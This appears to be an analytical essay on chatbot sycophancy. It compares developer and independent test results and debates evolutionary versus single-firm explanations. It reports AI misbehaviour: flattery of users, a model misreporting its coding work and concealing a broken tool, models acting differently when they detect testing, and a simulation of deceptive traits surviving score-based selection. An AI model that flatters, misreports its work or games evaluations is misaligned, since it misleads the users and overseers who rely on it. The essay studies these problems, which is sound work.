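OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. The older model would score 0% on a test made only of its own failures, while the newer one would score about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of resistance to misuse, where it expected older models to score badly because it had designed the prompts to defeat them.

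The score for long conversations also measures the share of messages that comply, so many conversations can contain a failure even when the score is high. If 98% of messages complied and the failures fell at random, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The compliance rate is probably much higher outside the test, since OpenAI chose difficult cases. But someone who talks to a chatbot for several hours a night will see even rare failures fairly often. A chatbot could also pass all these tests while overpraising every poem it read, because the tests cover only dependence and danger.

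In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, which gave a lot of excessive praise in moral reasoning. The company adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, so the new model may sometimes be too candid.

Claude's results on Anthropic's broader tests of user wellbeing have not improved with every release. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic addressed most of these problems by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had mixed results on a wider set of safety tests that included wellbeing. These tests cover much more than flattery, so they cannot show whether Claude has become more or less sycophantic.

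A fix in a system prompt protects only people who use the product that contains it. Business customers who use the same model through the API don't get the fix unless they write something similar. A developer can also add warmth to its app that testers never see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that most researchers test models through APIs, while developers commonly tune their consumer apps to be warm and supportive. It cites an earlier comparison in which researchers held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the app and the API. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the app, but the app and API results differed too much for one to stand in for the other.

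### Tests across developers

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest comparison. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. The researchers counted how many of the considerations in each reply supported that leaning.

Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Separate measures of agreement and flattery also showed no trend. How long a model reasoned before answering made little difference.

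The uniform prompts make these scores easier to compare over time than those in system cards, but the test covers only the first reply, so it would miss a model that gives in when the user argues back. All the models received the same system prompt, so the test also leaves out any personality a company gives its own app. In about 27% of cases, the grader found no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as an even split, which makes models look more alike. For models added after April 2026, they used a newer grading model because the old one was no longer available.

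Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic and then returned to roughly their earlier level. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where a higher score is worse. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small. In random pairs of replies, one from each of these two generations, the Gemini 2.5 reply would be the more sycophantic one only 19 percentage points more often than the Gemini 2.0 reply. Most of the rise was in particular categories and model variants.

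Another study found that sycophancy had grown. Gubailovsky (2026) describes it in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider. Two researchers, at least one of them at Stanford, collected 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after the first paper described them. For example, the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three faults had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

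| Source | Comparison | What it measures | Same test for all models? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor | Messages that comply with rules on emotional reliance | Within this system card only | Better |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | The company's own measures of sycophancy | Within this system card only | Better |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 102 models from 17 companies | Considerations that support the user's leaning | Yes, apart from a change of grader | No trend since 2024 |
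| *The Granularity Gap* | Three generations of Gemini | Average sycophancy score | Yes | Worse, then back to the start |
| Gubailovsky | 20 models, 2024 to 2026 | Known faults, using the original prompts | Yes | Worse |

The companies' results look better than the independent ones. One reason may be that a company compares a new model with the one it replaces, on tests it has been working to pass. Another is that the tests measure different behaviour. OpenAI could make its models much less likely to encourage dependence without changing how often they support a user's plan to lend money to a friend.

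Personal impressions will not settle whether models have become less flattering. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think ChatGPT's sycophancy is as bad as ever, but the reporter ran five tests and reached a different conclusion.

### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI's promise to let concerns about behaviour block a launch resembles policing because a version would no longer benefit from winning users through flattery. It also promised to let volunteers try some versions before launch and give direct feedback, which might have caught HH.

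Testing for sycophancy removes only the flattery that the test can detect. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied what happens when developers repeatedly choose models by their test scores. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and models with higher scores are copied more often. Each belief affects the test score and, separately, the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it improves the score but does harm.

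In the simplest version, if the test has nothing to do with real value, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, because half are harmful and half of those happen to score well. Selection raises the deceptive share to about 35%. If the test measures real value perfectly, no beliefs are deceptive. Most real tests are probably somewhere in between.

Another version has good beliefs, neutral beliefs, and deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but score as well as the good ones. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the initial pool, they rose to about 32% of the final population, because the test eliminated the low-scoring neutral beliefs but did not distinguish deceptive beliefs from good ones. Selecting more strictly on the score made little difference. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined better evaluators, tests that changed over time, and mutations that introduced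 new beliefs.

A sycophancy test could have the same effect if it caught gushing compliments but missed one-sided advice. The developer would reject the versions that gushed, release those that quietly took the user's side, and report an improvement. How large this effect is in real companies is unknown, since Eicher invented the distributions and real developers don't choose models by a single score. But the simulation is a good reason to keep changing the test and to hide some of it from the people who train the model.

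OpenAI does something like this when it tests whether agents respect restrictions. It built several of those tests only after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. The company also warns that its alignment results are less certain because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model that detected a sycophancy test could give candid answers during the test but still flatter users elsewhere.

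### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, and has since said it made them more reliable. Simulated conversations help with this problem, but they cannot show what happens to a person over several months. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that single-session tests miss harms such as regret, growing reliance and withdrawal from other people, which can build up from many small nudges even though each reply might pass on its own.

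One way to reduce flattery is to train models on long-term results. In its first explanation of the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would reduce the advantage of compliments that please users at first but later embarrass them. It would do much less to reduce attachment, because GPT-4o's most loyal users were satisfied for months and petitioned to keep it.

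Anderson and colleagues would measure regret, clarity and progress towards the user's own goals instead. These measures are hard to use in training. Suppose someone receives 200 replies from a chatbot in a month, leaves their job and later regrets it. The developer would have to find out about the regret, decide whether the chatbot contributed to it, and work out which of the 200 replies to make less likely. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to a single reply, so training tends to rely on it.

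### Written rules and chosen personalities

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH. The company now trains its models on many varied examples of how the rules apply in practice. Under the rules for GPT-6 Astra, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, or present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. Rules trained into a model resemble the defences inside an animal's cells. They work only as well as the training does, and someone must still check the result.

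Letting users choose a personality weakens the policing of flattery, because it gives part of the decision back to the person who enjoys it. Since late 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This helps users who dislike praise, because they can now reduce it. But people who most need an honest opinion may be the least likely to ask for one, and the Oxford experiments described earlier suggest that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

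More capable models may also be better at flattering on request. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed GPT-4o to be more sycophantic, talking to it still brought opposing users' choices closer together. The same instruction removed that benefit with the newer GPT-5.2. Neither model pushed people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Anderson and colleagues propose a different choice, in which users select a role for the AI: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. In at least one mode, the AI would aim at the user's long-term wellbeing, explain why it disagreed and let the user overrule it. Someone could choose the coach when calm and benefit from it later, when they were angry and wanted support. Making the coach optional avoids the paternalism of forcing criticism on everybody, but it also means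 the proposal would not reach people who never chose that mode.

### Who or what deserves the credit?

Public ridicule clearly made OpenAI withdraw HH and speed up its work on sycophancy tests. It cannot explain the whole shift to GPT-5, because most of the mockery ended with the rollback. The Raines' lawsuit cannot explain it either, because they filed it after GPT-5's release. Staff were already working on the problem in June 2025, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Some responded with stories about their own friends and relatives.

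Concern among staff has not always been enough to prevent harm. In 2020, OpenAI employees learned that users of Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their companions. Some employees, including Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought the arrangement too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

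At the time, OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot of its own. By April 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users, and its managers released HH despite their testers' doubts. Six months later, the company was preparing to lift its ban on adult content. This history suggests that staff values have more influence when less revenue depends on the decision, though one company's history cannot prove it.

The law has probably had its greatest effect on what developers choose to test. OpenAI's newer tests concentrate on self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance and users under 18, which are also the subjects of the lawsuits. Safety staff would have good reasons to test these subjects even without lawsuits, so the overlap only suggests a legal influence. Legal risk also seems to have contributed to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, about six months after the company first tried to retire it.

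Better training methods may have made candour easier to achieve, but they would have had to do more than ignore users' ratings. The open models that Yang and colleagues studied already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem before post-training. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice then rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

The growth of agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, gives developers another reason to value honesty. An agent that falsely reports having tested a program tells customers what they want to hear, and they find out when the program fails. In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke such claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. These are some of the clearest improvements in the system card,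 and they concern faults that paying customers can detect.

Incentives may also explain why models have nearly stopped inventing references but still agree too readily with users. A false reference annoys the user who looks it up and embarrasses the company, so neither has any reason to keep it. Many users like agreement, though, and few find out when it has misled them. Agreement is also harder to train away, because developers can check whether a reference exists but have to decide how far a model should support someone who is thinking of leaving their partner.

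## Is this selection at several levels, or one firm weighing the short run against the long run?

OpenAI withdrew HH, the most flattering version of GPT-4o, within days, long before annoyed customers could have put the company out of business. The simplest explanation, which needs no evolutionary theory, is that the firm misjudged what would serve it in the long run, found out and changed course. The multilevel account is useful only if it describes AI development reasonably well and predicts something that this simpler account does not.

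### What selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another, some kinds must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents successful.

Versions of a model meet these conditions fairly well. OpenAI made many slightly different candidates for the April 2025 update, users preferred HH, and later versions would probably have built on HH if the company had kept it.

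Replies are a harder case because a reply has no offspring. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection doesn't need literal reproduction. Each generation only has to resemble the one before, which is how ideas can evolve. Replies meet that standard too, because rewarding one changes the model so that similar replies become more likely.

Firms differ, and some grow faster than others, but it is less obvious what they pass on and to whom. Mostly, a firm keeps its own methods over time. Occasionally employees leave to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Yet Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI still had none among its release checks in April 2025, so the new company did not resemble the old one in how it tested for sycophancy. Firms also learn from competitors by hiring their staff, reading their papers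 or fine-tuning on their models' output.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less when companies copy each other so freely, because the lines of descent become tangled. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. Empires are a marginal case. They grow at different rates, partly because of their own strengths, but one empire doesn't clearly produce another. AI firms are similar. The table applies some of the features Boudry and Friederich discuss to each stage of AI development.

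| Feature of a clear Darwinian case | Replies in training | Model versions | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of variation | Enormous numbers of replies | A handful of serious candidates per update | A few large developers |
| Traits come from a few parents | Yes, from one model | Mostly, but developers borrow methods | No, firms copy each other widely |
| Success depends on the member's own traits | Largely, through its score | Largely, through tests and users' reactions | Partly, but capital, costs and timing matter too |
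| Nobody with foresight does the selecting | People set the scoring rules, then computers apply them | Staff make the final choice | Customers, investors and courts each decide for their own reasons |

With so few firms, it is hard to tell selection from luck. If flattery had no effect on the growth of three large developers, there would still be a one in six chance that the most candid grew fastest and the most flattering slowest. Even across the 17 companies whose models Conlon and Schwardmann tested, the correlation between candour and growth would have to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Flattery is unlikely to affect growth that strongly, since demand for code explains most of Anthropic's rise and computing bills explain much of Character.ai's fall.

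### One firm with a poor measure

Economists have a simpler way to explain why a firm might train a chatbot to flatter. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Hendrycks gives the example of a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. The dog rescued more children and got more steaks, but people eventually realised that it was pushing the children in. Similarly, a thumbs-up may be a reasonable sign of a helpful reply until a developer trains a model to earn as many as possible.

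Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1991 what an employer should do when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect their pupils' curiosity, so it may be better to link pay to scores only weakly. For a chatbot, user approval is easy to measure and candour is hard. Suppose training changes approval by *a* and candour by *c*, at a cost of:

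cost = a²/2 + c²/2 + γac

The number γ, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly approval and candour compete. When γ is positive, it is cheaper to gain approval if candour is allowed to fall. If the firm has no measure of candour at all, and we ignore random noise in the ratings, the best weight to put on approval in training is:

best weight = B₁ − γB₂

B₁ is what a unit of approval is worth to the firm in the long run, and B₂ is what a unit of candour is worth. In the table, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and γ is 0.5. The last column is what both changes are worth to the firm, minus the cost.

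| What the firm rewards | Weight on approval | Weight on candour | Change in approval | Change in candour | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, at its full value | 1 | 0 | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Approval, at the best weight | 0.25 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| Approval and candour, with a reliable test | 1 | 1.5 | +0.33 | +1.33 | +1.17 |

In the first row, the firm makes its users happier but ends up worse off. Relying less on ratings prevents the loss but gains almost nothing. With a reliable test of candour, the firm can give ratings their full weight again, because rewarding candour keeps training from reducing it. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI also blamed HH on too much attention to short-term feedback.

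This model has no competitors, so a monopoly would lose as much from a bad measure and gain as much from a better one.

### What would tell the accounts apart

If flattery is a measurement error, a firm should correct it once it has a better measure, however many competitors it has. The multilevel account predicts instead that flattery will persist where firms flatter about equally or seldom lose much business over it, unless the firms remove its advantage in training and testing.

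The withdrawal of HH fits the single-firm account well. OpenAI got new information from the public and acted on it before any competitor had time to gain much. The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 fits less well, because by then OpenAI's managers knew that the model flattered people and were no longer relying on a misleading measure. They had learned that some paying customers wanted the flattery, and they decided to provide it.

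Conlon and Schwardmann found no decline in sycophancy since 2024, which is also awkward for the single-firm account because tests for sycophancy have existed since 2022. Perhaps firms are too alike for customers to reward the candid ones. But developers may have measured the remaining sycophancy and decided that it does little harm, which would be a reasonable reading of Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment. The lack of a trend therefore doesn't settle which account is right.

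The two accounts are hard to separate partly because managers can anticipate losses. Unlike a hen, which cannot stop pecking in anticipation of the breeder rejecting her family, a company can change its model because it expects to lose customers. That change happens within the firm, so the between-firm part of the Price equation may be zero. If the threat of losing business deterred flattery perfectly, no firm would lose business over it. Counting failed companies therefore underestimates the pressure on those that survive.

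A better test would look at what happens to a firm that chooses candour even though it will lose users. Suppose a developer finds that a more candid version of its model would lose 2% of its daily users this year but bring in enough business customers to make up for the loss within three years. On the single-firm account, a patient developer releases it. If investors then move their money to a more flattering competitor, the candid firm may not be able to pay for its next model, and other firms will learn not to copy it. Competition would then be suppressing candour in a way that better measurement could not fix. None of the evidence so far shows a case this clear.

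### Breeding or natural selection?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will leave developers with little choice. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. He calls a trait selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. His examples include telling users what they expect to hear and being so charming that people become emotionally dependent on the system and object to deleting it.

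Hendrycks wrote this more than two years before ChatGPT users persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. He was right that users' attachment could help a model survive, but it helped GPT-4o for only about six months.

Hendrycks thinks it makes little difference that people choose which models to release. A developer that prefers a safer model may still have to release the one that sells, and if it refuses, a competitor will release something similar. He therefore sees no useful distinction between natural selection and the artificial selection that breeders practise.

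Boudry and Friederich think this distinction decides the question. Wolf packs and poodle breeding both meet Lewontin's conditions, but only blind selection reliably produces selfish animals. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from having puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI development is closer to domestication, but they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become dangerous if they escaped human control and evolved on their own.

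Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all push for AI systems so obedient and helpful that they become sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot would then be like a cocker spaniel, whose floppy ears exist because people find them cute. Boudry and Friederich think it adds nothing to the explanation to say that the spaniel's genes manipulate us into breeding more spaniels.

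They also deny that competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures came to light after one of its planes was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988, and the damage to its reputation and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. This is firm-level pressure at its most effective, but it depends on everyone hearing about a plane crash and knowing which airline was flying, and the harm from flattery is seldom so visible.

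Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. They are less reassured by the comparison with domestic animals. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they object that several parties select AI systems in turn. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that uses its model may select for engagement. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive to make profits, and explaining that doesn't require evolutionary theory.

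The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to evolve. Most of this debate concerns AI that escapes human control, but a chatbot can become more flattering even while its developer controls every release.

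Boudry and Friederich are right that people do the selecting, but this does not rule out selection at several levels. People also controlled reproduction in William Muir's experiments on domesticated hens and quail, and the results still depended on whether they selected individuals or groups. An AI developer faces the same choice when it decides whether to judge its model by single conversations or by the product's effect on the whole business.

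### Traits that nobody chose

Foresight protects a developer only from traits it notices. Darwin distinguished between breeders who aim for a trait and those who change a breed without meaning to, by keeping the animals they like best. He called the second process unconscious selection. A developer that releases whichever version wins its A/B test may be doing the same thing.

A trait can spread in this way if it merely tends to accompany a good test result. Suppose a developer tests five candidates for each update and releases the one that users like best. The average change in flattery is:

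change in flattery = r × i

Here r is the correlation between flattery and the test result among the candidates, and i is how far the best of five candidates typically scores above the average, which is 1.16 standard deviations if the results follow a bell curve. If r is 0.3, each update raises flattery by about 0.35 standard deviations. After five updates, as many as OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year, the total increase is about 1.7 standard deviations if each new set of candidates varies as much as the last. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery or measures it.

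The correlation of 0.3 is invented, so we need to ask whether this happens in practice. Training on users' reactions has produced habits that nobody wanted, such as the early goodbyes of Meta's chatbot and the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. But both habits arose during training, before any A/B test could have selected them.

HH, the best-known case involving an A/B test, is less clear-cut. The test favoured a trait that nobody had asked for, but managers knew of their testers' doubts when they released the model, so the release was not unconscious selection.

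Boudry and Friederich accept that developers understand their systems poorly, and compare AI to plant breeding before anyone knew about DNA, when a new variety of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. But they don't think this ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right for a drive to dominate people, since developers would try to remove it as soon as they saw it, but less convincing for flattery. People stop eating a potato that makes them ill, whereas they often rate a flattering chatbot above a candid one.

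### Rules that spread between firms

Harré's July 2025 framework proposes instead that firms pass on rules. It combines multilevel selection with the economist Masahiko Aoki's theory of the firm, which treats a company as a set of linked games. Each department, employee or algorithm responds to what the others do, and the company's rules determine what each of them gains or loses.

Harré takes his example of a good rule from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that successful communities punish repeated offences more severely than first ones. Harré adds this rule to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects each decide whether to betray the other. If both stay loyal, each serves one year in prison. If only one betrays, the traitor goes free and the other serves three years. If both betray, each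 serves two years. Each suspect therefore serves one year less by betraying, whatever the other does.

Now suppose each betrayal adds an extra penalty:

extra years = λ × k

The number k counts the player's betrayals, and λ sets the severity. Betrayal no longer benefits the player once λk is greater than one year. If λ is 0.4, this happens when k reaches 3. An AI developer could apply the same idea to its product teams by tightening its pre-release checks each time a flattering version got through.

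Rules like this spread if firms that use them do better than average. Harré writes this as:

growth in a rule's share of firms = share × (V − V̄), where V = benefit − cost

V is how well firms do under the rule, and V̄ is the average across all firms. Suppose half of all developers use a sycophancy test that adds 8% a year to their growth and costs them 5%. V is then 3% for these firms and zero for the rest, so the average is 1.5% and the share of firms using the test rises at a rate of 0.75 percentage points a year. If the cost rose to 10%, that share would start to fall, even though the test worked as well as before.

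This fits AI developers better than a model of firms reproducing and dying. OpenAI adopted sycophancy tests three years after Anthropic had one, and no company had to fail for the practice to spread. But the equation assumes a large population of firms that mix freely, whereas the leading AI developers are few and secretive. They can easily copy the idea of a sycophancy test, but not the parts that make a competitor's test good if the competitor keeps those private.

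Harré, too, writes about companies that use AI, and his cases illustrate the theory without testing it. In one, an Amazon scheduling algorithm gave workers less than eight hours between shifts. This complied with company policy, but absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. Harré sees this as selection against a bad set of rules, but it would have looked the same if a single firm were correcting an expensive mistake.

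Harré's extended version of the Price equation has a similar limitation. It has separate terms for people and AI systems, plus cross-terms for whether successful people tend to work with high-performing AI, and the reverse. Harré adds the cross-terms himself instead of deriving them from Price's equation, and they would be zero in a firm where everyone worked equally with every system. They are a useful list of things to measure, but they do not show that selection has caused any particular change.

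### A healthy firm can still harm its users

A deeper problem with comparing flattery to cancer is that a tumour harms the body it belongs to, while a flattering chatbot mainly harms its users, who are not part of the firm. If they keep paying, the firm has no reason to suppress the flattery.

In that case, the developer is more like a parasite than a body with cancer. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, which needs to get inside a grazing animal. It infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke's own cells can cooperate perfectly while the fluke harms the ant. Gardner's theorem has a similar limit, since it concerns a group's own success and not the welfare of anyone outside the group.

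Better policing inside a company therefore doesn't necessarily help users. If a company removed the needy farewells from its companion app but kept the hint about having "one more thing" to say, it would have suppressed a behaviour that harms the firm, as the theory predicts, but the app would still be holding on to people who want to leave.

Harré's framework allows for this because it separates fitness from performance. Harré suggests measuring an AI system's fitness by how often people use it and how much computing power it receives, and its performance by measures such as accuracy and output quality. A flattering chatbot can do well on fitness and badly on performance. But Harré's performance measures also include user satisfaction, which flattery can raise.

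Domestication does not solve the problem either. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good" and warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for killing. Muir's hens lived longer because hens stop laying eggs when they die, so the breeder's interests happened to match the birds'. A chatbot's breeder is the company, whose interests match its users' on some matters more than others. Both want working code, but the company can also profit when its chatbot tells someone that they were right to end a friendship.

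Firm-level pressures can also discourage good behaviour. Comforting conversations added to Character.ai's computing bills just as manipulative ones did, and OpenAI could lose customers because a model was candid with them.

Customers and investors reward the firm for its own results, and users' losses affect those results only if users leave, sue or warn others. This weakens the case for counting users as members of the group, which would preserve the analogy by making flattery a form of cheating whenever it left the firm and its users worse off as a whole.

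Even if users were perfectly informed, their choices would not protect everyone. When a chatbot assures a man that he owes his brother no apology, the brother loses something too. The man could know that the chatbot flatters him, enjoy it and renew his subscription every year. His brother may never have used the product and has no subscription to cancel, so he can't penalise the firm that way.
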